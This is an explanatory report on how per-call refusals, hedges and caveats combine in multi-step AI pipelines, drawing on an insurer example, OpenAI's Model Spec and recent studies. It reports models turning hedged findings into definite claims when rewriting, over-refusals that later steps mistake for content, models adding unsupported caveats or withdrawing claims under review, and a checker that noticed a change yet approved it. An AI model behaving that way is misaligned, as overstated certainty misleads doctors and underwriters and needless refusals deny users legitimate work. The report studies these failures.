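# How refusals, hedges and caveats add up across multi-step AI pipelines

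## How behavior designed for one call acts in a chain of calls

Developers train and test large language models largely on how well they respond to a single request. Part of responding well is declining some requests, marking uncertain claims with words such as "may" or "suggests", and warning readers when not to rely heavily on an answer. This works tolerably well when a person reads the response, because they can rephrase a declined request or look up a doubtful claim. But many companies now chain requests together, so most of a model's responses go straight into another request without a person reading them. Refusals, hedges and caveats can then multiply, disappear or turn into something else, and the final output can be wrong even though every response in the chain looks reasonable.

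A *call* is one request to a language model and the response to it. A *pipeline* is a system in which the output of one call or tool becomes input to another. It can be a fixed sequence of steps or an agent, which is a model that chooses its own next step and loops until the task ends. A *handoff* is the text or data that one step passes to the next, and a *run* is one complete pass through a pipeline or one complete agent task. A *per-call policy* is a model's regular behavior in a single call, such as when it refuses, hedges or adds a caveat.

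A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, while a caveat is an added statement that limits a claim or warns about its use. A refusal is a response that declines a request. It can come from the model itself or from a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and can block them. Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request. Abstention looks similar to refusal, but the model answers "unknown" because it lacks evidence, not because a policy prevents it from answering.

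Suppose an insurer has a 480-page inspection report on a chemical plant and is deciding whether to renew the plant's cover. A program splits the report into 48 ten-page parts. Calls 1 to 48 each receive one part and an instruction to summarize it in a paragraph. Call 49 merges the 48 paragraphs into a two-page summary. Call 50 uses that summary to recommend renewing, renewing with conditions, or declining. The handoffs are the 48 paragraphs and the merged summary. Call 50 doesn't receive the report itself, and the underwriter sees only call 50's output.

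### How policies add up, cancel out and distort

Small chances of refusal add up. A model that wrongly refuses one request in a thousand is a minor nuisance in a chat window, but the insurer's pipeline makes 50 calls for every report, and a refusal in any of the first 48 leaves a gap in the material that call 49 merges. Caveats accumulate too. If each of the 48 paragraphs ends with advice to consult a qualified engineer, call 49 receives that advice 48 times, and the one warning an inspector would care about is harder to find among the copies.

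One policy can also undo another. Suppose the inspectors wrote on page 212 that two thickness readings suggest corrosion in a pressure-relief line. Call 22 keeps the word "suggest", but call 49 has to fit 48 paragraphs into two pages and writes that the line is corroded. Hedging an uncertain finding is good practice, and so is being brief when the instruction asks for it, but call 50 then recommends declining cover because of corrosion that nobody confirmed.

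Distortion happens when a later step treats a refusal as content. Part 31 describes how the plant stores a toxic gas and how a leak would spread, and call 31 responds that it cannot help with this request. The program, which checks only that some text came back, puts that sentence where the summary belongs. Call 49 then receives 47 summaries, the refusal and an instruction to merge them all. It may write that the storage section contained no findings, or that the inspectors declined to comment on storage. Both statements would be false, but neither would stand out in a merged summary. Call 50 could then recommend renewal partly because nobody had reported a problem with the gas. The harm comes from the refusal together with the handoff, since a program that recognized the refusal and stopped for a human would have avoided it.

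### The chance of at least one refusal

The adding up follows a simple formula. Let *q* be the chance that a single call ends in a refusal, and *n* the number of calls in a run. One call goes through with probability 1 − *q*. If the calls are independent of one another, all *n* go through with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the refusal rate is 0.1%, an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, the chance of at least one refusal in a run of 50 calls is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. In a run of 500 calls, it is about 39%. Multiplying the number of calls *n* by the refusal rate *q* gives nearly the same answer for 50 calls but gives 50% for 500, which is too high because it counts runs with several refusals more than once.

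| Refusal rate per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |

Refusal rates this low are hard to detect in advance. A developer might run a component test, which tests one step on inputs the tester chooses, with 200 passages. At a true refusal rate of 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that the test produces no refusals. To keep the chance of any refusal in a 500-call run below 1%, the rate per call would have to be under 0.002%, or one refusal in 50,000 calls. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 150,000 calls in a row without a refusal.

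All of this holds only if refusals occur at random across calls, but in practice they depend heavily on the topic of the request. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the model to follow instructions except in "specific categories" that call for refusal or a restricted answer. The dangers it listed included chemical and biological weapons, violence and invasions of privacy. Refusals should therefore be concentrated among requests about toxicology, security research and personal records, and almost absent from requests about quarterly sales figures.

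Clustering concentrates refusals on fewer users. If 1,000 users each run a 50-call pipeline once and the average refusal rate is 0.1%, there will be about 50 refusals in 50,000 calls. If the refusals fall at random, about 49 users meet at least one, and nearly all of those meet exactly one. But if ten of the users work with toxic chemicals and face a refusal rate of 10% per call, while the other 990 never see a refusal, the average rate is still 0.1%. Each of the ten then has a 99.5% chance of at least one refusal and can expect about five in a single run, so the product does not work for them. Only 1% of all runs contain a refusal, compared with the 5% given by the formula, so a developer who watches that share would think the clustered case was better.

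That gap always has the same direction if the calls within each run are otherwise independent. Because (1 − *q*)^*n* is a convex function of *q*, differences in refusal rate between users lower the overall share of affected runs for a given average rate. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for the population, but it can be far too low for a particular user.

Clustering also makes retrying a refused request less effective. A passage on the spread of toxic gas is likely to draw a second refusal for the same reason as the first. If refusals were independent, one retry would cut the effective rate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and the risk in a 500-call run from 39% to about 0.05%. The resulting gaps matter to the insurer, because the section on gas storage is close to the reason for commissioning the inspection.

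### Where per-call policies come from

Developers write down how they want a model to behave, train it toward that description, and adjust it after release. When OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the document as guidance for researchers and trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's responses to train it. By October 2025 OpenAI was training its models to follow the Spec's principles, but it acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully reflect them. A published rule is thus good evidence of what a developer wants but weaker evidence of what a model does. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that other developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, and that there is little independent guidance on how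 to write them.

User complaints also shape the policies, and most of those users are people in a chat. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant followed user feedback about ChatGPT and reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" that could interrupt the flow of conversation. That standard is sensible for a chat, but it doesn't help determine which caveats an earlier call in a chain should pass to a later one.

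OpenAI raised a similar problem in September 2025 when it changed the Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model gives the part of an answer that it safely can instead of refusing outright. The company expected this to make responses more helpful and transparent, and a person is surely better off with a partial answer and an explanation than with nothing. But a program that detects refusals by searching for a stock phrase may fail to flag a partial answer. If call 31 summarized the storage tanks and left out how a leak would spread, its paragraph could pass for a complete summary.

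### Published rules on caveats, refusals and automated use

OpenAI's rules have addressed automated use from the start. The defaults it listed in 2024 included expressing uncertainty and treating interactive chat and programmatic use differently. Under the October 2025 version, the model should assume by default that it is talking with a person. A developer can signal otherwise by supplying a schema (a machine-readable template for the output) or by asking for something like just the code with no formatting. The model should then return exactly what the request asks for, in the exact format, without asking clarifying questions, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous.

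The insurer's pipeline gives no such signal. Its first 48 calls are requests for a paragraph in plain English, so under this rule the model would write as if for a human reader. The model could hardly do better by guessing. OpenAI noted in the same document that a request through the API, the interface other programs use to reach the model, gives the model no way to determine whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees. The rule works only if whoever builds the pipeline tells the model what kind of reader will receive its output.

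When the signal is present, the rule can itself remove a warning. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short function is meant to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts from zero and so wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers. A developer asks the model to add type labels and output only the modified code. The approved response adds the labels and leaves the bug in place without comment. When a user in a chat makes a similar request, the approved response adds the labels and points out the likely bug. The difference is reasonable, because a stray sentence of English in a code file can stop the program from running. But the model then has nowhere to report the bug unless the developer has provided a separate place for remarks.

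On uncertainty, OpenAI asked the model to speak up whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when the stakes are high. It ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking makes sense for one answer and one reader, but it is harder to apply when the person whose behavior matters is two calls away and may never see the hedge. OpenAI also told the model to express doubt by default in conversational language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. These phrases are short and easy to cut when the model has to save space in a later call. A program could more easily carry forward a numerical confidence stored in its own field. OpenAI also told the model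 to leave out uncertain details that are not essential to the response. In a chain, the model has to decide at call 22 which details are essential without knowing which ones it will need at call 50.

The rules on refusals come closest to what a pipeline needs. If the model cannot follow a requested format without breaking a higher rule, it should refuse, using the format's own way of refusing if there is one and otherwise breaking the format to refuse in plain text. In OpenAI's example, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. The model should say that it cannot answer, because either word could disclose private information. A program that accepts only "yes" or "no" would then fail visibly, which is inconvenient but safe. The insurer's program accepts any text, so it does not catch the refusal. A simple precaution is to give every step a recognized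 way to refuse, such as a status field that the next step must check.

In rare cases, a plain refusal would give away protected information, for instance by confirming a guess about how to make a weapon. OpenAI wanted the model to respond in those cases as if it did not know the information. Even a careful program later in the pipeline then cannot tell from the text alone whether the model withheld the answer because of policy or did not know it. OpenAI thought such requests were extremely unlikely in normal use, so the rule probably affects few pipelines.

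Most of these provisions are guidelines, the weakest level in OpenAI's order of authority, and developers can override them. An insurer could instruct every call to preserve hedges word for word or to attach a confidence score. A warning inside a handoff has much less force than such an instruction, because under the 2025 rules quoted text and tool output carry no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. If call 22 writes "do not rely on this reading without a second inspection", and the program passes that on as quoted text, call 49 may treat it as one more sentence to summarize.

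OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, so the 2025 wording may not match the current text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. The new version builds on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also changed some defaults and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

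In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, with guidelines still weak defaults that context can override. He noted one addition that applies directly to chains of calls, which is that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work or acting indirectly. This closes a loophole for harmful requests but does not cover how the next step should handle a refusal. Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. That difference might affect how a model words its caution, but it would not stop the insurer's program from pasting a refusal into a summary.

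### Bad combinations and ordinary errors

Many pipeline failures are ordinary errors, unrelated to caution, that later steps pass on. For example, call 7 might misread a pressure of 12 bar as 21, leading call 50 to recommend declining cover. Anyone who compared the seventh paragraph with pages 61 to 70 would find the mistake. By contrast, a reviewer who saw only the request and the refusal in call 31 might well approve of the refusal, or at worst call it overcautious, and would have no reason to expect a false statement about gas storage two steps later.

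A useful check is to judge each response against its own input and instructions. If one fails, the pipeline has an error. If all pass and the final output is still bad, the policies have combined badly. The lost hedge about the relief line falls in between. A strict reviewer comparing paragraph 22 with the merged summary would mark it as a mistake, while a reviewer who asked only for a short, readable summary would probably let it go. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix. A more accurate model would read the pressure correctly, but a model that followed its refusal policy more faithfully would leave the same gap in the summary, and only a change to the policy or the handoff would help.

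Existing work on pipeline failures deals mainly with errors. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen kinds of failure into three groups, depending on whether they arise in the model's reasoning, its input and context, or the surrounding system. One kind is hallucination, a fluent but false statement, which becomes especially dangerous in a pipeline because later tools work on it without any error signal. Another is overconfidence, where later components mistake confident wording for certainty, and validators and people skip checks they would otherwise make. The same mechanism would explain why losing a hedge between calls does damage, even if the first call was properly cautious. The taxonomy makes this mechanism plausible, but it draws on published literature and does not measure how often confident wording misleads a later step.

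Vinay's taxonomy and OpenAI's 2025 rules conflict on how a model should handle ambiguous requests. Vinay counts it as a failure when a model settles on one interpretation without asking, because every later step builds on the misreading. For programmatic output, OpenAI told the model to proceed despite some ambiguity and not to ask. Asking might not have helped the insurer, because nobody is there to answer call 31 in the middle of a run, and its question would have gone into the merge along with the 47 summaries.

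## Hedges that disappear when text is rewritten repeatedly

In the insurer's pipeline, call 49 changed a statement that readings "suggest corrosion" into a statement that the line is corroded. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make this kind of change when asked only to reword a text, and tested whether the problem grows when a model rewrites its own output several times.

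The paper's opening example comes from a real chest X-ray report. The radiologist noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. When Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, paraphrased the sentence, it dropped "possibly" and presented COPD as the explanation. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating COPD before considering the alternatives. The paraphrase is fluent and names a disease the radiologist mentioned, so a check for invented facts could easily miss the change.

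### Measuring a change in certainty

Let *c*(*x*) be how certain a text *x* sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *x*ₒ is the original and *x*ₘ is the model's version, the change in certainty is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

*Certainty distortion* is the share of texts in a dataset for which δ is not zero. Upward distortion is the share for which δ is positive, meaning the rewrite sounds more certain than the original, and downward distortion is the share for which δ is negative. The measure compares only wording, so a rewrite that turns "may cause" into "causes" counts as distorted even if later research confirms the causal link. Slight changes count as much as drastic ones, which makes the problem look worse in the headline percentages than it is.

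Nobody can observe *c*(*x*) directly. Earlier researchers trained small classifiers to score one text at a time, but these give almost every confident-sounding sentence the top score. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side. The judge sees them as Text A and Text B without being told which is the original, reasons about the wording of each, and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because models often favor a text for its position, the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers agree on the direction but not the strength, the weaker one counts. If they disagree on the direction, the pair counts as a tie.

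To check the judge, the researchers recruited people online and kept the answers of 129, each of whom compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. These people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. No single person could serve as the standard, so the researchers compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. The rank correlation was 0.34 for a typical person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge's answers thus match the average view better than most individuals' answers do, but its verdict on any one pair is not very reliable.

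Some of the reported distortion is probably noise. In an early test with 100 pairs of texts written to sound equally certain, a version of the judge rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain. It caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases.

### How often one rewrite changes certainty

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for sounding uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist would and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

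| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Medical, paraphrase | Medical, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Rewriting the findings as news changed their certainty the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced "These studies provide evidence that" with "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini made a similar change, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' voice and verbs. Human journalists also change certainty, but less often. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of cases when it compared the findings with news reports that people had written about them. This comparison is loose because the models received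 only one sentence about the research, and the journalists may have known more.

Most of the changes were small. If only pairs the judge called "clearly" different count as distorted, the rate for news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. That is still a lot for a pipeline that rewrites hundreds of claims. Four of the five models also still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

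On the full measure, most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. For scientific text, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced. On medical text, Llama 3.3 was the only model that clearly weakened claims more often than it strengthened them (about 20% versus 12%). This result may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues scored the same medical paraphrases with one of the older classifiers, Llama 3.3 strengthened 11.8% of claims and weakened only 1.2%, much like the other models. The classifier is cruder than the judge, but in tests on scientific sentences it tended to miss increases in certainty, not decreases.

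Part of the imbalance could arise because a tentative sentence has more room to be strengthened than one that is already certain. The researchers therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain originals. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain. Room for change therefore doesn't fully explain the bias toward certainty, which mainly affects tentative findings, where readers most need the hedge.

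When the models paraphrased or summarized 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. In whole findings sections of X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. Belem and colleagues did not validate the judge against human judgments for these longer texts, so these figures are less certain than those for single sentences.

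In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found a much bigger problem in clinical documents. They marked 9,184 phrases that express how sure a clinician was, from "no evidence of" to "cannot exclude", in 1,200 hospital notes and reports. Three models then summarized each document for the next clinician or rewrote it for the patient. Without suitable instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. The two studies count different things, which may explain much of the gap. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations without hedges, whereas Du and colleagues counted only statements that carried a marker. The rate of change can therefore be low across a whole document even when it is high among the marked statements.

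### Five rewrites in a row

Belem and colleagues simulated a chain by having each model paraphrase a sentence and then its own paraphrases, for five calls in total. They compared every version with the original. In scientific text, most of the change came in the first call, and both upward distortion (more certainty) and downward distortion (less certainty) then leveled off. In medical text, upward distortion kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one call and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points after the first call. Downward distortion stayed nearly flat, and below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

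Hedges often disappeared in small steps. One report originally read "There could be tiny pleural effusions", which are pockets of fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and eventually they "are present". In another chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that the image "suggested", then infiltration that it "evidenced". A reader who compared only neighboring versions might accept each step, because "could be" and "may be" mean nearly the same thing. The loss is obvious only when a later version is compared with the original.

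The share of strengthened sentences grows more slowly than the formula for independent refusals would predict. If each call had an independent 20% chance of permanently strengthening a sentence, about 67% of sentences (1 − 0.8^5) would be stronger after five calls, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 40%. Like refusals, the changes seem to be concentrated in certain texts. Half of the medical sentences already sounded certain, so they had little room to become stronger, and some hedges survived every rewrite.

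In the medical chains, sentences that had become more certain than the original also rarely went back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch direction later. A likely reason is that a sentence like "effusions are present" contains no trace of an earlier hedge for later calls to restore, whereas a claim that has become too weak still contains a hedge that any later call can remove.

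It is less clear why the scientific chains level off. The medical sentences contained 4.84 words or phrases expressing uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific ones, so the models had more of them to remove. Belem and colleagues treat this as a possible contributor, since the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

Each chain repeated one instruction with one model, whereas a finding in the insurer's pipeline passes through three calls with different tasks. The medical results suggest that three calls may be enough for hedges to disappear. Merging is far more likely to remove a hedge than paraphrasing one sentence, but the chain experiment did not test merging.

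### Possible causes

Shortening explains part of the effect. Hedges take up words, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still strengthened about half of the findings. Journalistic conventions can't fully explain the effect either, because the models also strengthened claims when asked for a plain paraphrase.

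Another possibility is that models strengthen the claims they believe. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific claim and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so belief alone explains almost none of the changes.

Two explanations remain open. Models may have learned each field's writing habits and apply them regardless of what the source says. For instance, science news tends to strip hedges, while radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt. The second possible explanation is training on human preferences. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models answering questions came to favor confident wording after such training, and that the preference data was biased against expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's effort to cut unnecessary caveats from ChatGPT's answers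 could have a similar effect. But answering a question is a different task from rewriting someone else's claim, and none of these studies compared rewrites from before and after preference training.

### Model size, decoding and instructions

Larger models sometimes did better. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. In the GPT-5.4 family, it was 44.3% for the smallest model and 46.1% for the largest, although the largest strengthened claims less often. On medical paraphrases, the Claude models hardly differed, and the best result was 11.1%, from GPT-5.4 mini, which was also the judge. The older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so bias toward its own writing probably doesn't fully explain that result. All of these models now have successors, but the trend across sizes gives little reason to assume that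 the problem is solved in the newer ones.

Developers often make a pipeline's output repeatable by using greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word. This setting raised certainty distortion by 9% to 20% across the models, mostly by strengthening claims, so random word choice can't be the cause of the distortion. Perhaps the most probable wording of a scientific claim is a confident one. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had found that controlling randomness and restricting the prompt reduced the general loss of information in chains made up mainly of translations. A setting that protects the facts in a text may therefore not protect its hedges.

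Instructions helped more, but much of the distortion remained. On the scientific tasks, Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and finally one to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The models' tendency to increase certainty was largely unchanged until the third instruction, which brought increases and decreases close to balance.

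Even when the errors balance on average, individual rewrites can still be wrong. Out of 100 paraphrases with the original prompt, about 27 sounded more certain than their source and 24 less certain. With all three instructions, about 19 sounded more certain and 21 less certain. The instructions made the models less likely to strengthen claims overall, but gave them no feedback on whether a particular sentence had kept its strength. For the insurer, overstating corrosion in one place does not make up for understating a cracked valve in another. Du and colleagues also found that telling models to preserve hedges did not fully prevent their loss in clinical text.

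One remedy Belem and colleagues propose is to compare each rewrite with its source and reject it if the certainty has changed. Such a checker can be misled. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made a single change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning was still the same. The other sentences were either left untouched or reworded by a model. Rewording them raised the rate of wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongful approvals rose from 12 of 73 to 60 of 77.

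In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash noticed a change, which it described as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but approved the passage anyway. A short checklist covering qualifications, frequency and scope, among other things, reduced DeepSeek's wrongful approvals to 1 of 78, though Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. A checker therefore seems to need an explicit standard as well as the original text. Kaliutau did not test how often models using the checklist reject faithful paraphrases, so its downside in a working pipeline is unknown.

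### Revision that adds caveats

In two recent experiments, however, caveats or hedges increased as models revised a text in response to criticism.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. In each of three rounds, a model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised it to address them. The researchers counted the qualifications that had no support in the original paragraph. GPT-5.6 Sol had added 3.3 per paragraph after the first round and 5.2 after the third, while GPT-6 Astra went from 4.6 to 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 had added fewer, at 2.2 after the third round. The paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length, so the number of caveats per word did not consistently rise.

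Most of the caveats appeared in the first round, and later rounds added fewer. The GPT models also withdrew 11% to 25% of the original claims in the first round, while Claude Opus 5.5 withdrew 1.2%. For example, one paper said a network had "better stability properties", and the revision said the researchers "do not claim" this.

The models added almost no caveats when they only polished the paragraphs for three rounds, so the wording of the request matters a great deal. In single rewrites, asking for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph also produced unsupported qualifications, even though the prompt did not mention reviewers' concerns. The polishing results don't contradict the loss of hedges that Belem and colleagues measured, because Liao and colleagues did not report how often polishing made a claim stronger.

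In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write market reports on 43 laptops. In one version of the team, a manager agent could send work back for revision up to twice, while in the other it could only comment. Reports from teams whose manager could send work back contained 53% more hedges per 1,000 words. Their first drafts were no more hedged than the other teams' reports, so the difference arose during revision. Second drafts typically kept about 88% of the first and added softer wording. The researchers counted words such as "may" and "could", which doesn't show whether the added doubt was justified.

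Some of the added caution is useful. Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's single rewrites against the full papers. Of the 18 changes that both regarded as retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. A smaller share of the added qualifications was warranted. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

An automated reviewer may not make that distinction. When Liao and colleagues removed only the unsupported qualifications from the rewrites, AI reviewers gave them overall scores that were lower by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. But four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's more cautious rewrites harder to read than its polished ones. A pipeline that chooses drafts by an AI reviewer's score could therefore favor the one with more caveats, even when the caveats add no information.

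## Uncertainty lost when one agent passes work to another

A model can remove a hedge by rewriting "may be present" as "are present", but many handoffs never contain a hedge in the first place. Suppose the insurer's call 22 has to return only a number for a pipe's wall thickness, and the figure in the inspectors' blurred table could be 6.2 or 8.2 millimeters. If the call returns 6.2, the next call receives no indication that 8.2 was almost as likely.

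*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave this problem its name. Confidence laundering happens when one step makes an uncertain choice and passes on only the choice. The next step then relies on it too heavily because it arrives in a clean, usable form. Earlier methods mostly estimate uncertainty at each step or add it up over a whole run, but these estimates do little good if they never reach the step that has to act on them.

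### How a close call becomes a clean query

An agent searching the web may consider several queries but has to send one. In an example from the paper, the agent gives three possible queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it sends the most probable query, the search tool receives the same words in both cases.

Entropy gives a rough measure of what disappears. If π(*y*) is the probability of each possible output *y*, the entropy is

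*H*(π) = −Σ π(*y*) log₂ π(*y*)

For three possible queries, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one is certain, to 1.585 bits, when all are equally likely. The first case has 0.33 bits and the second has 1.58, almost the maximum. Once the agent has sent its query, only one option remains, so the entropy of the handoff is zero in both cases.

A later step can't recover the difference from the query alone, because any calculation on two identical queries gives the same result. It may have other clues, such as search results that don't answer the original question. Shi and colleagues accept that checking for such clues is useful and often necessary, but it only detects signs of a problem after the choice has been made. A near-tie can be harmless if the three queries are rewordings of one another, because they will probably return much the same pages. The lost uncertainty matters when the alternatives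 lead to different conclusions, as the two readings of the pipe's thickness would.

An output is treated as reliable at the next step largely because of its format. A tool call must name a tool and supply its arguments, and a data field must hold the right type of value. Programs reject outputs that break these rules, so the ones that get through look sound. But the check only establishes that the next program can use the output. It accepts 6.2 and would also have accepted 8.2. Under OpenAI's rule on exact formats, call 22 also shouldn't add a remark about the blurred table outside the template.

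Ordinary errors are also harder to catch at later steps. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) found that in a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of planted false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that one step's instructions about what to write down limit what later steps can use, and that when information is lost, it helps to show the next step the original problem again.

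### From an uncertain founder to a confident answer

Shi and colleagues made up an example to show how the uncertainty disappears over several steps. A search agent must find out whether the founder of the company that created the iPhone was born before the founder of Microsoft. The wording implies that each company had one founder, but Apple had three and Microsoft had two.

The agent works out that the company is Apple, searches for its founder and settles on Steve Jobs. Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne would also fit the question, but the next step receives only Jobs's name. The agent then settles on Bill Gates for Microsoft, which leaves out Paul Allen. It finds that both men were born in 1955. It should then look up the full dates, but it answers yes, explaining that Jobs "was born in 1955, before Bill Gates, who was born in 1955".

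The answer happens to be right for this pair, because Jobs was born in February and Gates in October. It would be wrong for one of the other pairs:

| Was the Apple founder born first? | Bill Gates (October 1955) | Paul Allen (January 1953) |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs (February 1955) | Yes | No |
| Steve Wozniak (August 1950) | Yes | Yes |
| Ronald Wayne (May 1934) | Yes | Yes |

A careful reviewer would notice the problem with the dates, since the explanation puts 1955 before 1955. The choice of founders is much harder to notice because the answer doesn't mention any alternatives. If the next step accepts only "yes" or "no", a reviewer can't see either problem from that point on.

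They also need different remedies. The agent can resolve the dates with another search, but it has to ask the user which founders they meant or compare every pair. A confidence score of 60% would show that something was doubtful, but not which remedy the next step should use.

### Comparing four forms of handoff

Shi and colleagues tested how well different handoffs preserve uncertainty. They used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that often require facts from several sources, but withheld its reference passages. Qwen-1.5B, a small open-weight model, wrote a web search query, read the returned titles and snippets, and answered the question. The researchers chose a small model because a stronger one might have given stable answers to most questions.

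They ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the *semantic entropy* is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Dividing it by log 20 gives a scale from 0, when all 20 answers agree, to 1, when all 20 differ. They counted a question as highly uncertain if it scored at least 0.5 and no group held more than half of the answers. In an analysis of 600 questions, 79% met this standard, which is fairly demanding, since a split of ten, five and five answers scores only 0.35.

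The dataset's difficulty labels were little help in predicting which questions the model would be highly uncertain about. It was highly uncertain on 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones. A later step therefore can't decide how much to trust an answer just from how hard the question seems.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained a predictor to tell high-uncertainty questions from low-uncertainty ones, using only what the handoff contained. Every handoff included the final answer. Three of them each added a different item, which was a numerical uncertainty score, a written description of the uncertainty, or the model's internal state (the long lists of numbers it computes while producing its answer).

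| Handoff | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and single score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and written description | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor ranks cases. Here, it is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen high-uncertainty question as more uncertain than a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The predictor ranked two out of three such pairs correctly with a single score in the handoff, and about seven out of eight with the internal state.

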